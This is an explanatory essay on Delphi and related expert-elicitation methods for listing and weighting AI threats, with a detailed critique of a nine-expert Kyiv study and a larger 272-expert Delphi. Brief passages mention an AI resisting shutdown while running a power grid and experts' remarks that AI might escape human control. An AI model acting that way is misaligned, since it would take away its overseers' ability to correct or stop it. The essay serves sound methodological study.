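# Expert Lists of AI Threats: Collecting Them Separately, Pooling Them and Judging the Result

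## What Delphi elicitation is and where it came from

The Delphi method collects the judgement of a group of experts without bringing them together. The experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, receive a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. After the last round, an average of their answers serves as the group's answer. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian institute that then worked mostly on defence, devised the method around 1950 for questions about nuclear war. It is one form of expert elicitation, which means obtaining judgements from experts in a planned way and recording them so that others can combine and check them. Researchers and governments now use expert elicitation to ask how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm.

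People who assess AI threats ask experts because they often have few past cases to count. An insurer can work out the risk of a house fire from the number of houses that burned in past years and the cost of the damage. Some AI harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, leave a similar record. Many others have happened rarely or never, such as an AI system resisting being switched off while it runs a power grid, and a few years of use without a case are almost no evidence about the years to come. Even where counts exist, they may describe systems that nobody uses any more. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022) recommends elicitation when data are absent or uninformative and somebody has to make a critical decision anyway. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) points out that in many cases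 no measurement ever replaces the experts' judgements, and argues that these therefore deserve the same rigour as measurements.

How far such answers can be trusted depends on the evidence for them. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Norman Dalkey, one of the inventors of Delphi, divided the material that reaches a decision-maker into knowledge, which is well confirmed, speculation, which has little or no evidence, and opinion, which covers the broad range between them. He meant Delphi for opinion. He had little advice about speculation except to avoid it, and he found it hard to say whether a refined version of it would be of any use. A list of AI threats (ways in which AI could cause harm, as experts word them) tends to include both opinion and speculation. Each threat takes up one line on the questionnaire, whether it is a failure that engineers have already seen in tests, which is opinion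 in Dalkey's sense, or a scenario about systems that nobody has built, which is closer to speculation.

### From bomb targets to long-range forecasts

The first Delphi study asked experts to choose, as a Soviet planner would, the best set of industrial targets in the United States and to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. Linstone and Turoff's handbook *The Delphi Method* (1975) explains why RAND did not build a model instead. Collecting the data would have been very costly, the program would have been almost too large for the computers of the day, and guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy would still have dominated the output. A quantitative model of an AI catastrophe has much the same problem, because it still contains expert judgement but makes that judgement harder to see.

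RAND had already studied group judgement, mainly to find better statistics for combining individual opinions. By Dalkey's account, he and Olaf Helmer added repeated rounds with feedback in 1953. The project was secret, and they did not describe the method in a journal until *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), which gave its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts. In the meantime, Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had justified the method by arguing, according to *Delphi Method* (McKiernan, 2007), that expert opinion is a legitimate source of data in fields where scientific laws have not yet been found. The founders disliked the Greek name, and Dalkey protested that the method had little in common with an oracle.

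Today's threat lists descend most directly from Gordon and Helmer's (1964) *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, which took the method outside the defence world. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, 82 of whom answered at least one questionnaire, and ran six panels on subjects from automation to the prevention of war. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel's first questionnaire was open-ended and asked for inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The researchers collated the replies, pared them to 49 items and asked each panellist how likely each item was to arrive in each of several periods. They then worked out the year by which each panellist gave an item an even chance of having arrived, and reported the median (the middle answer) with the quartiles (the two values that enclose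 the middle half of the answers).

Gordon and Helmer judged that the panel agreed reasonably well on 10 of the 49 items. They used their own judgment to pick 17 of the other 39 for further rounds, and reworded some because they suspected that people had understood the same item differently. For one item, the widespread use of drugs to change personality, the median moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, while the middle half of the answers narrowed to a span of twenty years. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that the sharper wording had narrowed the range, and were even less sure what had shifted the medians. The panel's membership had also changed between rounds. The final figure therefore came from some mixture of second thoughts, new wording and different people, whose effects cannot be separated using the figure alone.

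The panel on war used a slightly different procedure. Its members proposed 42 distinct measures against a major war, and the researchers sent all 42 back to them to judge how desirable and effective each would be and how likely anyone was to adopt it. A modern threat study has nearly the same design, except that its experts list ways in which AI could cause harm instead of measures against war.

Delphi spread quickly after that. Dalkey guessed in 1969 that well over a hundred studies were finished or under way, and Linstone and Turoff thought the number might have reached 1,000 by 1974. Intelligence analysts used it to study military threats, as in the CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971). RAND also published the harshest early criticism, *Delphi Assessment* (1974), in which Sackman judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically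 unvalidated. He wanted more rigorous questionnaires to replace it for everything except informal exercises. Its use kept growing. Medicine has been the biggest user since the 1980s, according to Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*.

### What each feature was meant to cure

Dalkey defined the method by three features, each addressing a fault that psychologists had found in face-to-face discussion. Anonymous response was his remedy for dominant individuals. The person who talks most in a meeting has a large influence on the outcome, but Dalkey saw very little correlation between how much people talk and how much they know. On a questionnaire, all panellists answer the same number of questions, however talkative they are.

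His second feature, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, was meant to reduce what he called noise, meaning talk that seems to address the problem but really serves the interests of individuals or the group. Between rounds, a facilitator (the person or team that writes the questions and prepares the feedback, but doesn't vote) sends panellists only a summary of the previous answers. Panellists learn about one another's thinking only from this summary, so a careless or partial one can sway them all.

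The remaining fault was pressure to conform, which Solomon Asch's experiments had shown to distort individual judgement. Delphi addresses this with a statistical group answer. The facilitator applies an aggregation rule, a formula such as the median, to the last round's answers, so the exercise can end without anyone giving way, even if opinions still differ widely. Dalkey thought it probably more important that the formula includes every member's opinion. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list four features because they count repetition and feedback separately, but they describe the same procedure.

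In a chapter of the 1975 handbook, Murray Turoff drew up his own list of what goes wrong in committees, and some of it bears directly on threats. People hesitate to contradict a superior in public, cling to a position once they have taken it openly, and keep uncertain ideas to themselves for fear that they will turn out to be idiotic. An engineer who half suspects some strange way for a system to fail therefore has good reason to stay silent in a meeting, even though that kind of suggestion is especially useful for a list of threats. Dalkey admitted that Delphi's systematic procedures can also tempt people to trust the results too much, because they lend them an air of objectivity that "may or may not be spurious".

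Studies with "Delphi" in the title don't always have all the method's features. Linstone and Turoff chose on principle not to define the method tightly, and described it broadly as a way of structuring communication within a group. Khodyakov and colleagues describe a common medical version in which panellists meet in person between two rounds of ratings and so lose much of their anonymity. Readers of a threat study therefore have to check which features the researchers kept.

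### The list and the weighting

A threat study produces a list of what could go wrong and a weighting of how much each entry matters. The weighting may be a score, a rank, or a likelihood and a severity, and only a threat with both a likelihood and a severity is properly a risk. Published studies tend to present the list and the weighting as a single finding of the panel, although experts contribute to them in quite different ways. A threat goes on the list whether one panellist out of fifteen thinks of it or all fifteen do. In the weighting, one panellist's view is only one of fifteen numbers and may hardly affect the median.

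The simplest mathematical argument for pooling applies only to the weighting. Suppose a panel estimates a quantity whose true value lies above the panel's median. Every answer at or below the median, which is at least half of them, is then at least as far from the truth as the median is. The same reasoning holds if the true value lies below the median. The median is therefore always at least as accurate as half of the panel, a result Dalkey called a near-tautology. The argument doesn't extend to a list, which has no median. No formula can recover a threat that all fifteen experts overlook, and a confused entry from one expert stays until somebody removes it. Dalkey warned that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members.

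Most of the experimental evidence on Delphi concerns how well panels answer questions they are given. Classical Delphi opens with an unstructured round in which panellists name the issues that matter, but Rowe and Wright found that experimenters invariably leave it out and start from ready-made questions. Dalkey's own accuracy experiments of 1968 used almanac questions with known answers. Such experiments can show whether a panel's estimates are accurate, but not whether a panel asked to name dangers would name the right ones. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that their own attempt could not hope to uncover the unexpected. A study may therefore cite decades of Delphi research in support of its ratings and still have no evidence that its list is close to complete.

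### Five procedures under similar names

Several procedures grew out of the RAND design or alongside it. The estimating Delphi is the original. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967), which Helmer published as Helmer-Hirschberg, describes a version in which the facilitator sends four questionnaires about one quantity and invites anyone whose estimate falls outside the middle half of the answers to defend or revise it. In a ranking-type Delphi, the panellists generate items, the facilitator removes duplicates, and the panel ranks the rest.

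Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969 with almost the opposite aim from the original Delphi. He held that there are no experts on a policy question, "only informed advocates and referees", so the facilitator looks for the strongest opposing views among ten to fifty people and does not try to reconcile them.

The name "nominal group technique" is confusing because a nominal group is, strictly, a set of people who work alone and whose answers someone else pools, but in the technique the members talk to one another between private judgements. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also puts a discussion between two private estimates, and its users do not press the experts to agree. Hemming and colleagues tried it remotely with 76 participants, who forecast 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, including starfish density and wind speed.

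| Procedure | What the facilitator asks for | Do the experts meet? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating Delphi | A number, date or probability, over several rounds | No | A median with the range of the middle half |
| Ranking-type Delphi | Items for a list, then an order of the items that survive | No | A ranked list |
| Policy Delphi | Options, arguments, and ratings of desirability, feasibility, importance and confidence | Not during the rounds; a committee may meet afterwards | The options with the case for and against each |
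| Nominal group technique | Private judgements before and after a discussion | Yes | An equally weighted average of the final judgements |
| IDEA protocol | A best estimate with a lower and an upper bound, before and after a discussion | They discuss, in one place or remotely | A combined estimate with an interval |

The table covers only some elicitation protocols. Soares, Colson and colleagues compare five protocols for healthcare decisions in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, and only IDEA and a modified Delphi overlap with the procedures above. The ranking-type Delphi is the closest fit for threats because it produces a list and a weighting in one exercise. IDEA starts from finished questions, so researchers who want probabilities from it must first get their list of threats elsewhere.

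### The steps of a threat exercise

1. Question. The facilitator decides what will count as a threat, to whom, and over what period.
2. Panel. The facilitator chooses experts whose knowledge together covers the question.
3. Separate lists. Each expert writes down threats alone, before seeing anyone else's, as nine experts on AI did in an exercise in Kyiv.
4. Merging. The facilitator decides which entries from different lists state the same threat and replaces them with one. Gordon and Helmer passed over this step in a few words, though it determined which 49 items their science panel ever got to judge.
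5. Rating. The panellists score or rank the merged threats, or give probabilities for them, and an aggregation rule turns their answers into one figure for each threat.
6. Feedback. The facilitator returns a summary, ideally with reasons as well as numbers, and the panellists may change their answers. Rating and feedback repeat until the answers settle or the facilitator calls a halt.
7. Report. The facilitator publishes the list and the weighting. Turoff wanted the summary of a policy Delphi to mark the items that had split the panel into camps, and those on which only a few members had felt able to judge at all. A threat report needs the same marks, because an average score in the middle of the scale can come from either kind of item.

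## A complete exercise: nine experts list AI threats in Kyiv

In November 2023, Vitaliy Tsyganok, Holota and colleagues in Kyiv presented an exercise in which they asked nine experts what threats the development of AI poses, merged the answers, and had the panel score the merged list. The ITS-2023 Conference Program Committee, which included Tsyganok, selected their modest paper, *Expert Analysis of Potential Threats from the Intensive Development of Artificial Intelligence*, and 22 others from 48 submissions. It came out a year later in CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Information Technologies and Security* (2024). The exercise makes a good worked example because it is small enough to follow from start to finish, and the researchers go through the steps in order and acknowledge most of their shortcuts. They do not call it a Delphi, but it resembles a ranking-type Delphi that stops after the first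 set of scores.

### The panel and its brief

The nine experts came from the Institute for Information Recording of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences, the Ministry of Defence, the Yevheniy Berezniak Military Academy and the firm Infozahyst. Infozahyst makes equipment that intercepts and locates enemy radio signals, and its chief executive says in JED's *Spotlight Q&A with Iaroslav Kalinin, CEO, INFOZAHYST* (2025) that about 300 of its systems were in the field when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. Three of the four employers work in defence. Tsyganok and colleagues do not report how many experts came from each employer, what they knew about AI, or whether any of the paper's authors, three of whom work at the institute or the academy, also sat on the panel.

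Everyone worked remotely through Consensus-2, a web system for collecting expert judgements. Kadenko, Tsyganok and colleagues describe it in *An Overview of Decision Support Software* as a cloud service in which a group splits a problem into its parts. Here the problem was the threats posed by the development of AI tools, and the parts were the individual threats.

The researchers concentrated on threats from people's uncontrolled use of AI tools and gave less attention to the possibility that AI might escape human control and make its own decisions. None of the eight threats on the final list describes an AI system acting against the wishes of the people who run it. Because the study had directed the experts to other threats, this omission doesn't show that they thought such behavior unlikely or unimportant.

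The researchers knew about the worry, since their introduction describes the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, held earlier the same month, as showing real international concern about AI getting out of human control. Experts also raised the subject in side remarks. One thought that AI might escape human control once it could gain knowledge independently by planning and running experiments. Another suggestion was to limit the ability of AI tools to check their own results in practice. The paper includes these remarks, but nobody scored them.

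### The 10% rule

Each expert wrote a personal list of the "most influential" threats. Tsyganok and colleagues define an influential factor as one that accounts for at least 10% of the total value of all influences on the situation. The shares of all threats add up to 100%, so no more than 10 threats can qualify. The researchers wanted a list of about that length so that an expert could keep all of it in mind while scoring it. They based this on psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of human information processing, which found that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two.

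The rule is hard to apply because an expert working alone has to judge each threat as a share of a total that includes threats only other people will think of. "Influence" also differs from both likelihood and severity, so two experts could agree about how probable a disaster is and how many people it would hurt, and still disagree about whether it passes. The rule also filters the lists before anyone else has seen them. If an expert thinks of an unusual threat and puts it at 5% of the total, the rule excludes it, even if none of the other eight would have thought of it.

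According to the paper, the panel produced 46 entries, with five to seven from each expert. Those figures are slightly inconsistent. If nine experts each listed at least five threats and the total was 46, eight of them listed five and one listed six, so nobody listed seven. The error doesn't affect the result. The experts typically listed about five threats, half as many as the rule allowed.

### From 46 entries to eight threats

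If all 46 entries had been different threats, and each had at least a tenth of the total influence, their shares would have added up to at least 460%. Many entries therefore had to be duplicates, or some experts had to be wrong about the shares. Merging dealt with the duplicates, and a vote dealt with the rest.

The facilitator, whom the researchers call the expert organiser or knowledge engineer, had ChatGPT sort the anonymised entries into groups with the same meaning and supervised the result. Tsyganok and colleagues advise telling the model to make no more than 15 groups, so that roughly seven threats remain after the panel rejects the weaker ones. They also recommend connecting the model to the elicitation software through its programming interface instead of using the chat window, so that the facilitator can fix the model version, the output format and how much of the earlier conversation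 the model keeps.

The ceiling of 15 is somewhat questionable because the researchers based it on the length of list they wanted, not on how many distinct threats the experts named. If the experts had named 20, ChatGPT could have followed the instruction only by grouping different threats together. Tsyganok and colleagues do not report how many groups ChatGPT made or how often the facilitator corrected it.

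There was good reason to supervise a model of that generation. At the same conference, Andriichuk, Kadenko and Florek-Paszkowska reported a test in which GPT-3.5 suggested rewordings of experts' entries on information technology and security. Human judges accepted 614 of its 1,104 suggestions without changes but found that 365 (33%) distorted the content, often because the model mishandled specialised terms. The test didn't measure grouping errors, but a model that misreads a term could easily put the entry in the wrong group too. These results are for GPT-3.5, and newer models need to be tested separately.

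Next the panel chose the best wording in each group by majority vote, with every vote counting equally. Tsyganok and colleagues point out that equally weighted votes often produce ties, which were broken by a random draw among the tied wordings. The panel may therefore have gone on to score wordings that were picked by chance, which matters when two wordings in a group differ in scope.

Voters could also choose "none of the listed", and if most of them did, the whole group disappeared from the list. The researchers take this to mean that the threat had too little impact or was not a threat at all. But an expert who considered the threat serious and every wording bad had to choose the same option. In a fuller account of the procedure a year later, Tsyganok, Beselovskyi and colleagues let experts abstain from any vote and allow the organiser to add wordings of his own to the groups, which gives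 him direct influence over the content of the list.

Eight wordings survived. The paper also names seven themes around which the entries clustered:

- loss of human creativity
- falling employment
- violation of privacy
- dangerous experiments
- manipulation of data, intentional or not
- giving AI the right to decide to take human life
- mistaken decisions by AI to take human life

These themes do not match the eight threats. Each group could supply only one wording, so there must have been at least eight groups. The final list includes a shift of military and industrial leadership between countries, which fits none of the themes, and it has no clear counterpart to the theme of mistaken decisions to kill. In their conclusions, the researchers nevertheless present the seven themes as the study's findings instead of the eight scored threats, although the panel never rated the themes.

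### The scores

The experts scored the importance of each surviving threat on a 7-point scale, and the system added up the points. The researchers then divided each threat's points $P_i$ by the points for all eight:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_8}$$

The eight totals add up to 308, so the first threat's share is 47/308 = 0.1526. The table shortens the wording of the threats. Its last column, which is not in the published figures, divides the points by nine, assuming that all nine experts scored every threat.

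| Rank | Threat | Points | Share | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Giving AI the right to decide to take human life, in military or civilian settings | 47 | 0.1526 | 5.2 |
| 2 | Disinformation through fake news and fake sources | 45 | 0.1461 | 5.0 |
| 3 | Loss of human creativity through over-reliance on AI | 42 | 0.1364 | 4.7 |
| 4 | Problems with employment | 38 | 0.1234 | 4.2 |
| 5 | Threats to freedom because people become easier to identify | 36 | 0.1169 | 4.0 |
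| 6 | Dangerous experiments that anyone can conduct with AI's help, for example in genetics or nuclear physics | 35 | 0.1136 | 3.9 |
| 7 | Forecasting errors after the introduction of AI in the "PDRS", leading to bad decisions by the expert | 34 | 0.1104 | 3.8 |
| 8 | A shift in military and industrial leadership between countries that can train advanced AI and those that cannot | 31 | 0.1006 | 3.4 |
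| | Total | 308 | 1.0000 | |

The researchers don't explain "PDRS", which is probably a mistranslation of the Ukrainian for "decision support system". If so, the seventh threat concerns the kind of software that the institute develops. The eighth mentions detecting targets in complex environments as an example of what advanced AI can do. A panel from another field, such as nursing or banking, would probably not have listed either threat.

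Tsyganok and colleagues interpret each share as a part of the total threat from AI development. That would be true only if the list were complete and a threat scoring six were twice as large as one scoring three. Neither is likely. The shares also depend on the length of the list, since eight threats with equal scores would each get 12.5%. If the panel had voted out the eighth threat, the first threat's share would have risen from 15.3% to 17.0% (47/277), even though no expert had rated it higher.

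The 10% rule was supposed to apply to the final list too, and the eighth threat only just meets it. A tenth of 308 is 30.8 points, and the threat has 31. If one expert had given it one point less, it would have had 30 out of 307, or 9.8%.

The paper gives the totals but not the individual scores, so we can't tell how far the experts agreed. The fifth threat could have received its 36 points from nine experts who all gave it a four, or from an evenly divided panel that gave it four sevens, four ones and a single four.

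### What the researchers left out to save time

Tsyganok and colleagues prefer pairwise comparison to a points scale. In pairwise comparison, an expert judges two threats at a time, and the facilitator derives weights for the whole list from those judgements. Eight threats form 28 pairs, so nine experts would have had to make 252 judgements instead of giving 72 scores. The researchers considered that too laborious for the time they had.

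They also skipped the consistency check and treated the scores as consistent enough to combine. In their own paper, they warn that this is risky, because an average of contradictory estimates is like the average temperature of a hospital's patients, from which a doctor learns nothing about any of them. Tsyganok, Olenko and colleagues (2024), in *Determining adequate consistency levels for aggregation of expert estimates*, used simulations to work out how consistent pairwise comparisons must be before they are combined. On an index where 1 means perfect consistency, they set the threshold at 0.94 if a 10% error in the resulting weights is tolerable, and at 0.76 if a 50% error is. Those thresholds do not apply to a points scale, but the researchers could still have checked how close the nine experts' scores were to one another.

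The exercise also had no round of controlled feedback on the scores. Normally the facilitator would return to experts whose judgements were too inconsistent and invite them to revise. In Kyiv the experts scored the threats once, though they had seen one another's anonymous wordings during the vote.

Finally, the exercise left out competence weights, which give more influence to experts who know more about the question. In 2011, Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk concluded in *Significance of Expert Competence Consideration While Group Decision-Making Using AHP* that only panels of about 50 or more experts can safely ignore differences in competence. By Tsyganok's own standard, this panel of nine needed the weights.

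The researchers concede that the simplifications reduce the reliability of the results "to some extent", but consider them justified in this study. For future work they recommend abandoning points scales. If five experts score a threat out of 100 and four of them give it equally low marks, the fifth can lift it well above the other threats by awarding the maximum. Experts can also collude by overrating one threat and marking down the rest.

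### ChatGPT's list beside the panel's

As an experiment, the researchers also asked ChatGPT 3.5 what threats might arise from the development of AI. It gave six: job losses, data privacy and security, AI weapons, ethical considerations, dependence on technology, and failure to control.

Four of these have a rough counterpart on the panel's list. Job losses match the employment entry, privacy matches easier identification, weapons match the right to decide to kill, and dependence matches over-reliance, although only the experts tied it to creativity. "Ethical considerations" is more of a heading than a threat. ChatGPT explained the sixth by saying that AI may develop too fast for society to control its expansion and use. This describes a failure of government rather than a system breaking free, so it isn't the loss-of-control scenario that the panel's list lacks.

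The experts' list has four threats that ChatGPT's does not: disinformation, dangerous experiments, forecasting errors and the shift in leadership between countries. ChatGPT gave one answer to a general question, whereas nine experts contributed threats under the 10% rule, in a study that leaned towards human misuse. The difference between the lists therefore doesn't measure what expertise adds. Still, the comparison takes little effort and is worth copying. When half of a panel's list also appears in a chatbot's first answer, the other half deserves a closer look because it may contain the experts' less obvious contributions.

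Tsyganok and colleagues also claim that combining the experts' subjective knowledge turns it into group knowledge, or "collective intelligence", which is "more reliable than the original individual knowledge". They did not test this. The study has no questions with known answers and no second panel, and the researchers did not compare any single expert's list or scores with the group's against an outside standard. No test is needed to show that nine lists together cover at least as much as any one of them, but this holds only until the vote. After the vote, the final list can lack a threat that one expert had put at a tenth of the whole, and the procedure does not show whether the majority was right to drop it.

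## Setting the question and choosing the panel

A facilitator decides much of what a study can find by wording the question and choosing whom to ask. The Kyiv researchers asked for the "most influential" threats, a phrase with at least three meanings. Suppose two experts hold the same beliefs about the next five years, shown in the table with invented figures.

| Threat | Chance within five years | Deaths if it happens | Effect on other threats |
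|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with cloned voices | 99% | Almost none | None |
| A pandemic from a pathogen designed with AI's help | 1% | 1,000,000 | Slight |
| AI developers skipping safety tests to beat rivals | 80% | None directly | Makes most of them likelier |

An expert who takes "influential" to mean likely will rank voice fraud first and the pandemic last. One who takes it to mean severe will rank the pandemic first. One who takes it to mean contributing to other harms will rank the skipped tests first, even though they kill nobody directly. If each expert may name only a few threats, their lists will differ, and a reader will think they disagree about AI when they have only interpreted "influential" differently.

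The Kyiv researchers' 10% rule is closest to the third meaning, but the prompt on the experts' screens probably did little to make that clear. Tsyganok and colleagues show that it asked for factors that affect more than 10% of "the achievement of the goal", where the "goal" was the threats posed by AI tools.

A much larger study shows how much the answers can depend on the question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi in late 2025 with 272 experts and a ready-made list of 24 threats. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each threat would be, and separately picked the three threats that most concerned them. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among the concerns but 20th by severity. Competition between developers tied for the highest severity but was not among the five most common concerns. The wording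 may not explain all of the difference, because experts could pick any threat as a concern but rated severity only in their own fields.

### What to fix beforehand

The facilitator must first decide whether entries should be causes or consequences. The list of 24 mixes causes, such as competition between developers and failures of governance, with consequences, such as unemployment and environmental damage. If a company in a race releases a model that helps someone make a bioweapon, the event fits under "competitive dynamics", "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Those three categories tied for the highest severity, at 3.49 out of 5, and a reader who treats them as separate dangers is partly counting the same one three times. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, but say they chose the list partly because its categories were designed not to overlap. A simple remedy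 is to ask experts to describe every threat in the same form, such as who does what with AI and who is harmed.

The time horizon matters as much, because an expert who expects AI systems to escape human control around 2040 will leave that threat off a five-year list and put it at the top of a thirty-year one. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because they thought that a shorter period would tie the answers to today's systems, and that ten or fifteen years would add uncertainty without making the results more useful. The Kyiv prompt had no time period, so each expert had to supply their own.

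Whoever sets the question must also decide whose harm counts. One of the 24 entries concerned the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale could happen to an AI system. The experts were told to adapt the column on human rights, and many found that difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the entry out of their main charts and warned against reading its low ratings as a judgement that AI welfare doesn't matter. The scale also omitted harm to animals.

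Experts also need to know what to compare the harm with. One panellist raised the case of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. The study could count all of those deaths, or only the ones that a realistic alternative would have prevented. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients can't get, the two counts could be very different.

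Assumptions about countermeasures can reorder the list of threats. Saeri and colleagues asked for two sets of estimates, one in which organisations and governments carry on as they are and one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers at about 17% in the first case and 7% in the second. The number of threats with a chance of at least 10% fell from 18 to five. If the question hadn't specified a scenario, some experts would probably have answered for one case and some for the other. Even so, the researchers described the efforts only briefly and concede that experts may have imagined different policies.

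Breadth affects the numbers through simple arithmetic. The chance that at least one of two things happens is

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

which is never smaller than the chance of either alone. Two independent threats with a chance of 6% each become, as a single entry, a threat with a chance of 11.6%. Neither would have passed the 10% mark alone, but the combined entry does. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from a state's autonomous weapons to a lone criminal with a chatbot, so its high place owes something to its width. Saeri and colleagues accepted broad entries because narrower ones would have multiplied the experts' work. The facilitator can at least keep the entries about equally broad.

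The wording of a question also affects the answers. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% did when the question specified letting "radicals" hold meetings. The longer question defined the idea better but also contained a loaded word. In a threat study, "rogue AI" would be loaded too. Rowe and Wright recommend definitions just long enough that everyone answers the same question, and balanced framing, such as stating both how many people would die and how many would survive.

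A pilot test catches some of these faults with little effort. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while they filled in the questionnaire. The draft counted a loss of more than $10 billion as catastrophic, and the testers pointed out that this was too low. Some threats already cost more than that every year, so the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion.

### An open first round or a ready-made list

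In an open first round, the experts name the threats themselves, as in Kyiv. With a ready-made list, they judge threats that the facilitator has chosen. The list in the 272-expert study came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. All the experts saw the same definitions, which makes their answers comparable, and another panel could judge the same list in a few years. But the list can contain only risks that had been published before the compilers finished. An expert who thought of a 25th threat could mention it in a comment, but the panel would not rate it.

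Rowe and Wright favour an open first round because experts may otherwise have to answer questions they consider unbalanced, incomplete or irrelevant. Experimenters have hardly tested open rounds, however. They also take more work, since somebody has to merge the answers, and the brief can still narrow those answers, as it did in Kyiv.

According to Khodyakov and colleagues, medical panels often replace the open round with a review of the published evidence. Such a review is better suited to choosing between known treatments than to finding dangers that may not be in the literature yet. They also describe a compromise, in which panellists suggest missing items and the facilitator adds those with enough support. Requiring support is a mistake when collecting threats, because the open round is meant to catch even a danger that only one expert has noticed. A study that looks for new threats should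 begin with an open round and only then bring in a published list, to see what the panel has missed. If the aim is to compare familiar threats, a ready-made list is better.

### Who counts as an expert

Saeri and colleagues admitted people with at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Most met both criteria. These criteria are easy to check and publish, but they measure exposure to the subject, which may not make anyone's judgement more accurate.

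Rowe and Wright's first principle for panels is to use experts who know the domain, though they call the evidence for it slight. In a 1971 experiment, staff of a computing company and naval personnel estimated facts over several rounds. Their accuracy rose on questions from their own field and fell on other questions. Rowe and Wright also cite wider research in which expertise helped more with assessing the present than with predicting change. An AI threat study has to do both, and its experts may be more reliable on what current systems can do than on what will happen in five years.

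When criteria are so crude, it is tempting to choose experts by reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether reputation predicts performance. They studied 123 experts in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, on subjects such as quarantine, frog biology and public health. The participants ranged from novices to people with 50 years of experience. After brief introductions, they privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each would do on test questions. A person's status was the average rating from their colleagues. Each group then answered between five and ten factual questions from its own field, usually discussed the answers, and answered again in private.

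In the six groups, people's ratings of their own expertise correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them, at between 0.68 and 0.94. But status was a poor guide to accuracy. Its correlation with the size of people's errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 in the first round and from −0.47 to 0.12 in the second. A negative correlation means that people with higher status were more accurate. None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant.

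Status may still be related to accuracy, since only a fairly strong correlation can reach significance in groups of 13 to 25 people, and five of the six second-round correlations are negative. Pooling them by group size, which Burgman and colleagues did not do, gives about −0.18. Status would then account for about 3% of the differences in accuracy, too little to justify building a panel around famous names. Only one workshop's most highly regarded person beat the group's average after discussion, and only slightly.

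Hemming and colleagues found much the same among the 76 participants in their Great Barrier Reef study. Title, age, type of employer and route of recruitment made no clear difference to performance. There was some evidence that the 54 people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the other 22, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

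Burgman and colleagues recommend open selection criteria, broad panels and test questions, and found that only one person in 124 refused to take part on those terms. Asking people to rate their own expertise is easier but less dependable, since Rowe and Wright found several studies in which self-ratings were unrelated to measured expertise. The 272-expert study nevertheless used self-ratings to decide who judged which threat.

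### How many people, and how different

Rowe and Wright recommend between five and 20 experts. Larger panels bring more knowledge, but they also cost more and produce more irrelevant argument and more material for everyone to read. Little experimental evidence supports this range. One study compared Delphi groups of five, seven, nine and 11 members, another compared groups of three, seven and 11, and neither found a clear difference in the accuracy of answers to set questions. Extra members may still add threats to a list after they stop improving estimates, so there is little reason to apply the upper limit of 20 to an open first round.

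The usual panel size depends on the format. Khodyakov and colleagues give 9 to 18 people for a panel that meets in person and 40 to 60 for one with an online discussion, while a questionnaire without discussion can include hundreds. They warn that it is not rare for half the panel to drop out, which would leave four or five people on a panel of nine. The facilitator should therefore recruit more people than the study needs. Even a large panel may include few experts on a particular threat. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the number of experts who claimed relevant expertise ranged from 34 to 163, depending on the threat. Environmental harm had the fewest, and it was among the five threats that stayed above 10% even with countermeasures.

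The variety of experts probably matters more than how many there are. Rowe and Wright advise choosing people whose combined knowledge covers the whole problem, because different experts can correct one another's gaps and misunderstandings. For AI threats, that means people who build the systems, people who study crime, weapons, labour markets or elections, and people who work where AI is in use. Variety of employer matters too, as the Kyiv panel's leaning towards defence suggests, and so does variety of country. Of the 211 experts in the larger study who gave a region, 79% came from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and two from Africa.

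Khodyakov and colleagues suggest checking how much the result depends on which experts are on the panel. The facilitator randomly assigns the experts to two panels, runs both in the same way and compares their lists. If the lists differ widely, neither deserves much confidence. If they match, the result is repeatable with that pool of experts, but if the pool leans one way, both panels will too.

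### Who agrees to answer

People who worry about AI may be more willing than others to spend hours on a survey about its dangers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of claims about AI, declined to take part in an early 2010s survey about when machines would reach human-level ability, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes his refusal and describes an attempt to check whether people who had not replied held different views. The researchers picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by personal email. Only three answered, and their forecasts were not clearly more sceptical than the rest. Three answers are too few to show whether the people who had not replied were more sceptical, and those as hostile as Dreyfus would presumably have refused again.

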